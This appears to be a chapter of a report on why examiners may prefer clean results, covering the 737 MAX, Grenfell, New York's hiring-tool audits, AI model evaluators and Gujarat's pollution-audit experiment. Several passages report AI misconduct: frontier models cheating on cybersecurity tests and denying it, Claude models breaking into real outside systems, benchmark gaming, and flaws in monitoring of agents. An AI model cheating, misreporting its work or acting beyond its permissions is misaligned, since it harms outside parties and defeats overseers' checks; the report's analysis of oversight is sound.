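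An official who has approved a product may also have a career interest in not finding its flaws. Suppose she hears that the product may have a flaw. If the flaw is real and she does nothing, there is a one in five chance that it causes an accident that people trace to her approval. If she investigates, she will find the flaw and have to admit her mistake. Investigating is then better for her career only if the admission harms it less than a fifth as much as the accident would. If the admission would do more harm than that, she may well investigate anyway because she cares about the people at risk, but she would be acting against her own interests.

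A small budget also gives an agency reason to prefer a clean result, which closes the file. A bad result leads to hearings, appeals and perhaps a lawsuit against a company with more lawyers than the agency has.

None of this is corruption, because nobody pays the official, and a replacement would inherit the same minister, budget and past approvals.

A small budget can also make an authority miss problems it wants to find. One way to tell an underfunded authority from an unwilling one is to look at what it does with information it already has or could get cheaply.

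### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the results of an 18-month investigation. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it using an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers. Some Boeing employees checked parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA saved money and gained engineers who knew the planes, and Boeing avoided waiting for government staff.

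Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus, and it wanted the 737 MAX to seem so similar to older 737s that pilots would not need simulator training. Airlines also gained if the FAA found little difference between the planes, because simulator training is expensive. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots turned out to need the training.

The 737 MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The committee found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the test, but the FAA did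 not hear about it.

In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. FAA staff agreed, without knowing that Boeing had redesigned the software to act more strongly and at lower speeds. A jury later acquitted the pilot of defrauding Boeing's customers by deceiving the FAA. In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who did checks for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

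When the FAA certified the plane in March 2017, its officials could fairly say they did not know about much of what was wrong with it. They had less excuse after the first crash. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor, and in December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

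The committee blamed "regulatory capture" and also accused Boeing of concealment. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists concealment among the report's five main factors. But concealment can't explain the FAA's decision not to ground the plane after the first crash, because by then the agency had its analysts' estimate. Grounding the plane would have meant admitting that a certificate less than two years old was wrong, and hurting one of the country's biggest exporters. Nobody has shown that officials consciously weighed these things, and they may have believed that pilots would cope until the fix arrived.

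Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee accepted that a compliant aircraft model could still have two crashes, and concluded that the regulations needed to be fixed.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment the year before had covered the building in panels containing highly flammable polyethylene. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, criticised almost every company involved in the refurbishment and found "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of the cladding and insulation, as the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* recounts.

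In 2001, the government paid for large fire tests of different claddings, and a system using panels with the same kind of polyethylene core burned violently. The government kept the results confidential and did not tighten its guidance.

From 2004, Arconic, which made the panels later used at Grenfell, had test results showing that the panels burned far worse when bent into box shapes, called cassettes, than when riveted flat. Arconic did not give these results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier whose income comes from the manufacturers it certifies. In 2008, the BBA issued a certificate that did not distinguish between the two forms. The BBA later kept the certificate in force even though Arconic was not answering its requests for more information. Most of the panels at Grenfell were cassettes. Arconic denies that it misled certifiers, customers or the public.

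Celotex made most of the insulation. In 2014, a wall containing its product failed a fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that was by then private. Celotex passed a second test using fire-resistant boards, which BRE's report did not mention. A body representing councils' building inspectors then certified the insulation for tall buildings without properly examining Celotex's claims.

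| Party | What it had to go on | What it gained from a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Its own 2001 tests | Lighter regulation, and no need to admit that its guidance was weak |
| Arconic and Celotex | Their own failed tests | Sales |
| The BBA and BRE | Incomplete data (BBA), and a test they had run themselves (BRE) | Fees from manufacturers |
| Building inspectors | Certificates from others | Quicker approvals |

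The builders and the landlord also benefited, since the panels were cheaper than the zinc the architects had first proposed. The residents had the strongest reason to want the truth, and some complained about fire safety, but they could not test the walls.

The manufacturers' deception mattered a great deal, though a certifier that insisted on seeing every test might have caught it. The inquiry found that the BBA's need to attract and keep customers conflicted with its need to be rigorous. The government's part is closer to a pure case of preferring not to know, because it already had the 2001 results and did not depend on the manufacturers' honesty. In 2013, after a fire at another London block killed six people, a coroner asked the government to review its guidance on fire safety, and it had not finished the review when Grenfell burned. The inquiry concluded that enthusiasm for cutting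 regulation had so dominated the responsible department that officials ignored or delayed even matters of life and death.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require audits of AI systems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tools for racial and gender bias, and must post a summary of the results online. Here too, the company pays its own auditor, and a city agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, enforces the law.

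The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares groups' chances of success. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, but an employer that posts a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs material for a lawsuit.

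Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Among 391 employers, they found 18 posted audits and 13 notices, which the law also requires. Only 14 of the 267 employers with openings in the city had posted an audit.

Nobody can tell whether the approximately 95% of employers without an audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool does not count. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

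Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. This resembles the drug companies' unpublished trials, though Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results. Employers do have a financial reason not to post a bad result, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more.

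Even posted audits can hide a problem if applicants leave out their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's success rate to the men's is 0.9. If the tool also rejects 20 women who did not state their sex, the women's true success rate is 45 in 120 and the ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that missing data could often conceal ratios below 0.8.

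The agency was unlikely to discover any of this, because it waited for complaints. Applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the agency's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

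The Comptroller's staff also did a back-check, repeating the agency's review to see whether it was accurate. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 are real and include the agency's one, the agency missed 16 of the 17.

A small budget could explain why the agency reviewed only 32 companies, but it explains the missed cases less well. The agency had not used its own workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though either would probably have cost little. That looks like indifference, but it may have been inexperience with a new kind of law. The city could have gone on believing that employers were complying if the Comptroller, a separate public authority with no employers to please and no earlier reviews to defend, had not found otherwise. The agency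 accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### What governments can demand of AI developers

Governments that want to test the most advanced models still rely heavily on the developers' consent. Anthropic bypassed the UK AI Security Institute for the first time when it decided not to submit Mythos 5.1, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

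Later in September, AISI did not get early access to new models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models. A US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when the article appeared, so the only public explanation came from the government. The same policy might explain the Mythos 5.1 decision, but the reports don't establish that.

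By October 11, the White House had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Britain's AI minister said AISI would keep its early access.

US officials wanted to review the model first, which is sensible when a model is good at finding security holes, so this does not show that they wanted a clean result. But a foreign tester can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work, and people in Britain feared that Washington would become the only reviewer, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Outsiders would then have had little idea how strict that review was. The White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published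 it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

On September 29, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the US will stick to self-regulation. The promise of independent audits is valuable, especially since six competitors made it together and each can complain if another breaks it. But a company that breaks a "morally binding" promise risks embarrassment but not a fine. The government has also put its name to the accord,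 so a damning audit could embarrass the White House too.

AISI is the best evidence that a government tester can still want to find problems. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI does not license models, so it has no past approvals to defend, and a striking discovery adds to its scientific reputation.

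### When authorities act hard

Officials also fear disasters, and some are very strict. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. By law, the company could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency, kept asking for better evidence despite repeated pressure from the company. By the time the company withdrew its application, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Economists have since argued that drug regulators are often too cautious because the victims of a bad drug are much easier to identify than the patients who died waiting for a good one.

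The FAA has acted quickly too. In January 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 after batteries overheated on two planes, although nobody had died and the agency had certified the model less than two years earlier. So neither Boeing's importance nor a recent approval always makes the FAA hesitate. The burnt batteries left little doubt that the plane had a defect, whereas after the first MAX crash people could still blame the pilots or the airline's maintenance.

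These cases are evidence that authorities do not always prefer a clean result. They also suggest that officials are strictest when the harm is visible and people will know whom to blame. Kelsey is a partial exception, since she withheld approval before anyone knew about the birth defects, though she had already seen reports of nerve damage. A regulator overseeing an AI model may have no visible harm to point to, such as a burnt battery or an injured patient.

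New York's agency has become much tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers. In a pay case like that one, an agency can compare what workers received with what they were owed. To enforce Local Law 144 as firmly, the agency would first have to find out which employers use automated hiring tools.

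## Whether the argument holds for AI, party by party

The argument about clean results fails if even one capable party wants to find the truth, and the developer is by far the most capable party in AI testing.

### Which flaws a developer wants to find

A clean result helps a developer sell its model, reassure investors and release on time. Releasing on time matters especially because leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A two-week delay therefore uses up about a quarter of the time before the model's successor arrives.

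But developers also lose money on faulty models. Customers complain or cancel, and the developer's own engineers rely on the same models for their work. Whether a developer wants to find a flaw depends largely on whom it would harm and how soon.

Suppose any serious finding would delay a release and cost the developer $300 million. One possible flaw makes the model delete customers' files. If it stays in, there is a 90% chance that customers take away $1 billion of business. The expected loss is $900 million, so the developer is much better off finding the flaw. Another possible flaw lets users get past the safeguards on dangerous biology, with a 1% chance of leading to a disaster that costs the developer $20 billion. The expected loss is only $200 million, so the developer would save money by not finding the flaw. If the disaster would also cost everyone else $500 billion, their expected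 loss is $5 billion, but the developer does not pay it.

These invented figures assume that the developer would act on what it found. It could instead find the second flaw and release the model anyway, but then, unlike a developer that never looked, it would have files showing that it had known, which would be a problem in court.

It also matters how hard a problem is to fix. OpenAI needed only a week to correct the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, and a developer can readily welcome a finding like that. Some other problems have no easy fix. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game those benchmarks. A developer that proved this about its own model would lose much of its evidence that the model was safe,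 and would have no settled method for replacing that evidence.

### Bad news that developers publish

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic could have blamed the configuration mistake alone, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

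In September, OpenAI released six reports on concerning behaviour by its models and promised to publish more regularly, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026). Cotra says both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

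A developer that hid every problem it could would not have made any of these disclosures. But they are weaker evidence about how hard developers search for problems. The break-ins affected outside systems, whose owners might have discovered them and told the press, so Anthropic may have had little to gain from silence. A developer could also report every flaw it finds and still have reason not to look for more, like the examiner in the effort model.

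Slowing down training is more persuasive, because it delays the developer. It also makes sense for a selfish developer, since a model that ignores its instructions endangers the company that trains it. However, outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for what they did. Cotra complains that developers don't make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove.

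The argument therefore applies to developers for some flaws but not others. They have good reason to look for anything that would upset customers or damage their own systems, but much less reason to look for rare dangers to the public or for signs that their safety tests do not work.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whether or not the developer pays. Kalkar and colleagues add that even an unpaid evaluator may face limits on what it can report, and that developers have reportedly set very short deadlines. A short deadline can cause even an evaluator who wants to find problems to miss them.

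Evaluators' career interests can also discourage critical reports. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluation called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary, plus shares. The evaluator worries that after a critical report the company would neither hire him nor invite him back, so he writes a favourable one. A stricter rule could address the job offer, but Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address the hope of future access.

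On the other hand, AI evaluators can gain from finding problems. A credit analyst who found more bad mortgages only made trouble for the agency, but a researcher who discovers a startling flaw in a famous model can publish it and impress colleagues, donors and future employers. In the effort model, this increases *R*, the reward for finding a flaw.

Developers also do not always punish bad news. Seven months after a METR employee found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, the company let in a team from METR. This is the opposite of what Bak-Coleman's evaluator feared, but it is only one case, and the vulnerabilities may have been the kind of flaw a developer is glad to know about.

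OpenAI's choice of evaluators is also hard to explain if it only wanted leniency. The four organisations it signed up in November include METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But a developer can choose strict evaluators and still limit what they see, and Mowshowitz, like other critics, thinks the access OpenAI gives falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

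Access alone may not be enough either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting company, would evaluate its models from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That figure is for investment in capacity, so it can't be used to work out how much Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate its models.

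Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Its evaluators will be embedded in Anthropic, so they should be able to watch a model develop during training. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic will fund its independent evaluator directly, a clear example of the company-pays model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. This admission is unusually frank, but it does not reduce the conflict of interest.

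Accenture is also a major customer, which Stanciuc describes as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, as well as Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore stands to earn money when its clients adopt Claude, and a damaging report about the model would make them less likely to do so.

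In the effort model, *F* is the business an examiner loses by reporting a flaw. Here it would include some of this consulting work as well as the evaluation contract. Auditors that also sell consulting to the companies they audit have a similar problem. Accenture sells consulting mostly to other businesses, but its income from them still depends partly on the reputation of the product it is evaluating.

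On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and other specialists published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they work inside, and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture does not seem to meet the first condition, though the letter does not mention it. Some signatories work for evaluators that could do the same job, so they are not entirely neutral.

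There is a reasonable case for Accenture too. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), so it does not depend on Claude alone. If Claude fails for a client, the client will probably blame Accenture as well as Anthropic. Accenture also knows how businesses use these models, and the money could pay for far more staff than most nonprofits can afford.

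These are good reasons to expect Accenture to look hard for flaws that would disrupt its clients' work. They are less convincing reasons to expect it to look hard for dangers that would never affect a client, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. As with audit firms, Accenture might easily survive losing Anthropic's business, but the people in charge of the account might lose their jobs.

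### Nonprofits and their donors

METR is a nonprofit and has tested Claude models without pay. In October 2026, Anthropic gave it access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says that an evaluator needs, among other things, to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company it evaluates.

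*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's own test for conflicts of interest. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test can cover friendships and past jobs as well as money.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has, an objection that would apply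 equally to a larger evaluator with no social ties to Anthropic.

Evaluators that take no money from developers need other funding. Bak-Coleman traces links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He finds that some billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, later worked at a philanthropic fund, and now runs the evaluator Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil investors funded the organisations that checked oil companies.

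His argument is about how the field looks from outside, and he does not show that any donor has softened a finding. He expects some readers to reply that certain donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Even so, the mapping study of system cards found that the same few funders support much of the field. One donor's preferences could therefore affect several evaluators at once.

Other critics have the opposite worry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under attack for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Many of its donors believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator that depends on them might find it easier to raise money after an alarming result than after a reassuring one.

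Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators not earn more for finding more failures, but that rule would not remove this pressure, because a foundation could follow it and still prefer to renew the grants of researchers who share its fears. Some evaluators also sell products. Apollo Research advertises a monitoring tool called Watcher, and worrying news about AI agents presumably helps sales, just as ad fraud helps companies that sell fraud detection.

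The harm this bias does depends on the kind of finding. If an evaluator reports that an AI agent can escape a developer's monitoring, the developer can repeat the test. A broad judgement that a model might one day seize control is much harder to check, so a donor's outlook could influence it more. Exaggerated warnings would also make people less willing to believe accurate ones.

If safety-minded donors do push evaluators towards alarming results, those evaluators do not prefer a clean result, so the second premise of the argument is false for them. Their bias may partly offset the developers'.

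### What customers want from an evaluation

Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, interviewed businesses that use AI systems. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* concludes that these businesses need independent assurance "they can point to" but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot really tell which evaluators can do the work.

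A manager who has recommended an AI system may need an evaluation to show her boss or a regulator. A favourable one lets her go ahead and gives her some protection if the system later fails. A more thorough one would cost more and might end the project, and her boss probably could not tell the two reports apart. She is in much the same position as the marketing manager who would rather not measure ad fraud.

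Clients often help set the test as well. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she always has to work with clients to define good performance, because clear standards do not exist. This helps fit the test to the product, but it also lets a client leave out a question it would rather not have answered.

Some customers do want to find problems. One of Chowdhury's clients in the car industry worried that an AI system might distract drivers. No benchmark covered this, so her company had to devise a test. She also sees clients running several different tests on one product instead of relying on a single score. A business that only wanted a certificate would have little reason to pay for this extra testing.

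The car company could face lawsuits and lost sales if its system caused crashes. Another of Chowdhury's examples is an insurer that uses an AI agent to decide whether a customer's appeal is valid. If the agent wrongly rejects appeals, the insurer saves money, at least until customers or regulators notice. The insurer therefore has less reason to check for wrongly rejected appeals than for wrongly accepted ones.

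Most customers have even less reason to investigate the rare dangers that worry governments. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions gains nothing from learning that the model could help someone make a virus. A biotechnology company might lose useful features if that discovery led to stricter safeguards.

The people Fathom quotes sell evaluation or auditing services, so they benefit if readers think customers need more help. Contracts would be better evidence of what customers insist on, but businesses usually keep them confidential. In New York, several auditors of hiring tools had clients who paid for an audit and did not post it, which is consistent with the idea that some businesses only want good news. But those clients did find out how their tools performed, and may have fixed them.

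An AI certificate also gives customers limited protection so far. Fathom reports that liability is almost entirely unsettled when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, so a business cannot count on the evaluation as a defence. If courts began to accept any certificate as a defence, more customers would want one and would have reason to choose the evaluator most likely to grant it.

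### How far AI testing meets the four conditions

The harm from a missed problem often falls on other people. The break-ins affected outsiders, as an attack with an engineered virus would. But everyday failures mostly hurt the customers who paid for the model, and a model that misbehaves inside its developer's company hurts the developer. AI testing therefore meets this condition only in part, for misuse and some accidents. If humans lost control of AI altogether, developers' staff would suffer with everyone else, but they would already have collected their salaries and shares. They may also refuse to see the danger, as in Bénabou's model of groupthink.

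Developers keep detailed records of what their models do, so they can often trace an incident to a particular model. Showing that a particular evaluator should have caught the flaw is much harder. The evaluator may have had a few days, a narrow assignment and an earlier version of the model, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anything goes wrong. Evaluators also have little reason to fear a penalty while liability is unsettled. The condition that a miss is hard to trace therefore holds for most evaluators and partly for developers.

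Anyone with an account can test a released model's ordinary behaviour, and millions of users effectively do so every day. But outsiders cannot examine the model's training, a version without safeguards, or a model that the developer uses only in private. The condition that outsiders cannot look for themselves therefore holds partly for released models and almost completely for private ones.

The argument also assumes that outsiders cannot tell a hard search from an easy one. This holds up well for AI, since few standards define a thorough evaluation and system cards include little about how hard the testers tried. Another premise is that people search less hard for problems they would rather not find. This is plausible, but the best evidence for it is about financial auditors, not people who test AI.

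The argument's weakest premise is that every party able to look for problems gains more from a clean result than from an accurate bad one. Developers want to find many flaws themselves, and some customers pay for difficult tests. AISI and METR gain respect from discovering problems, and METR's donors may want it to find them. Taken literally, the premise is false for AI, and AI testing only partly meets the first of the four conditions.

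AISI and METR can examine an unreleased model only with the developer's permission, and customers can test only what the developer sells them. The developer is often the only party that can look for rare dangers to the public in an unreleased model without asking anyone, and it may have good reason not to look very hard. Paying evaluators from a different source would not change this unless they also had a right to examine the model.

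## Taking the choice and payment of the examiner away from the company

If examiners go easy on the companies that choose and pay them, someone else could choose and pay the examiners. Hardly anyone has tried this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. So they set one up with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and ran it for two years.

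### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a pollution audit every year. An audit firm visits three times, samples the factory's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports its readings to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified every audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

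Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Under a random draw, 240 of them carried on as before and 233 came under new rules:

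- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutant at the same place.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

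Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without looking too good.

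Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories the researchers assigned to them than at the factories that hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

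The factories also polluted less under the new rules. A survey about six months after the last audits found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for factories far over the limits, so one slightly over had little to fear from an honest report.

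A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules made the difference look larger. Capping their readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because other samples from the same factories were also very high.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The measures were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomised. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

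Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. If factories still hired their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with back-checks. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money without doing better audits, or pass it back to the factory as a bribe.

The false readings in Gujarat were mostly fabricated, and an auditor can decide to stop fabricating readings. Sincere bias, like that of the flat-fee advisers in the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, may be harder to remove. Assigning auditors to companies might reduce this bias if auditors stopped thinking of themselves as working for the company, but the Gujarat results provide little evidence either way.

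A pollution reading also has a right answer, which another person can measure ten days later. Another person can similarly check an AI evaluator's score on a fixed test, but not the evaluator's judgement of whether a model would behave well in an unfamiliar situation.

Gujarat had a regulator that wanted accurate readings and punished the worst polluters, so not every party preferred a clean result. Researchers drew the auditors' names and raised the money for the pool, so nobody had to collect fees from unwilling factories, and factory owners had no permanent official to lobby. The experiment also ended after two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

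### A fund administrator for AI

Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI, but as a permanent institution. The evaluators would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. One public or nonprofit body would decide which organisations qualify. A separately governed "fund administrator" would handle the money and the assignments:

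1. A law obliges developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their models will require.
2. Qualified IVOs bid for an evaluation. Each bid sets out the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence the IVO will need.
3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects bids that lack the necessary skills or security. It then compares the costs of the others, and may rotate the work among them.
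4. The developer can object that the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work. It does not see the findings, so they can't influence the payment.

An arbitrator would make binding decisions in disputes over access. If the developer still withheld something important, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer would not pass by keeping information secret. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto.

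Kalkar and colleagues borrow from several existing institutions, none of which is a complete model. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of US public companies, and the law makes those companies pay for it. This shows that a government can force an industry to fund oversight. But each company still hires its own auditor, so the auditor can lose the client.

Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews of their clinical trials. A company can't take its application to a more lenient reviewer, so the FDA doesn't lose a client when it turns a drug down. This comes closer to making the examiner independent of the company, although drug companies still run the trials themselves, with the results described earlier.

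In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". The firm pays, and it loses the choice of reviewer only when the regulator makes the appointment itself instead of leaving it to the firm. Even then, a reviewer that also sells consulting may hope to work for the firm later. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar procedure for getting a second opinion on disputed findings.

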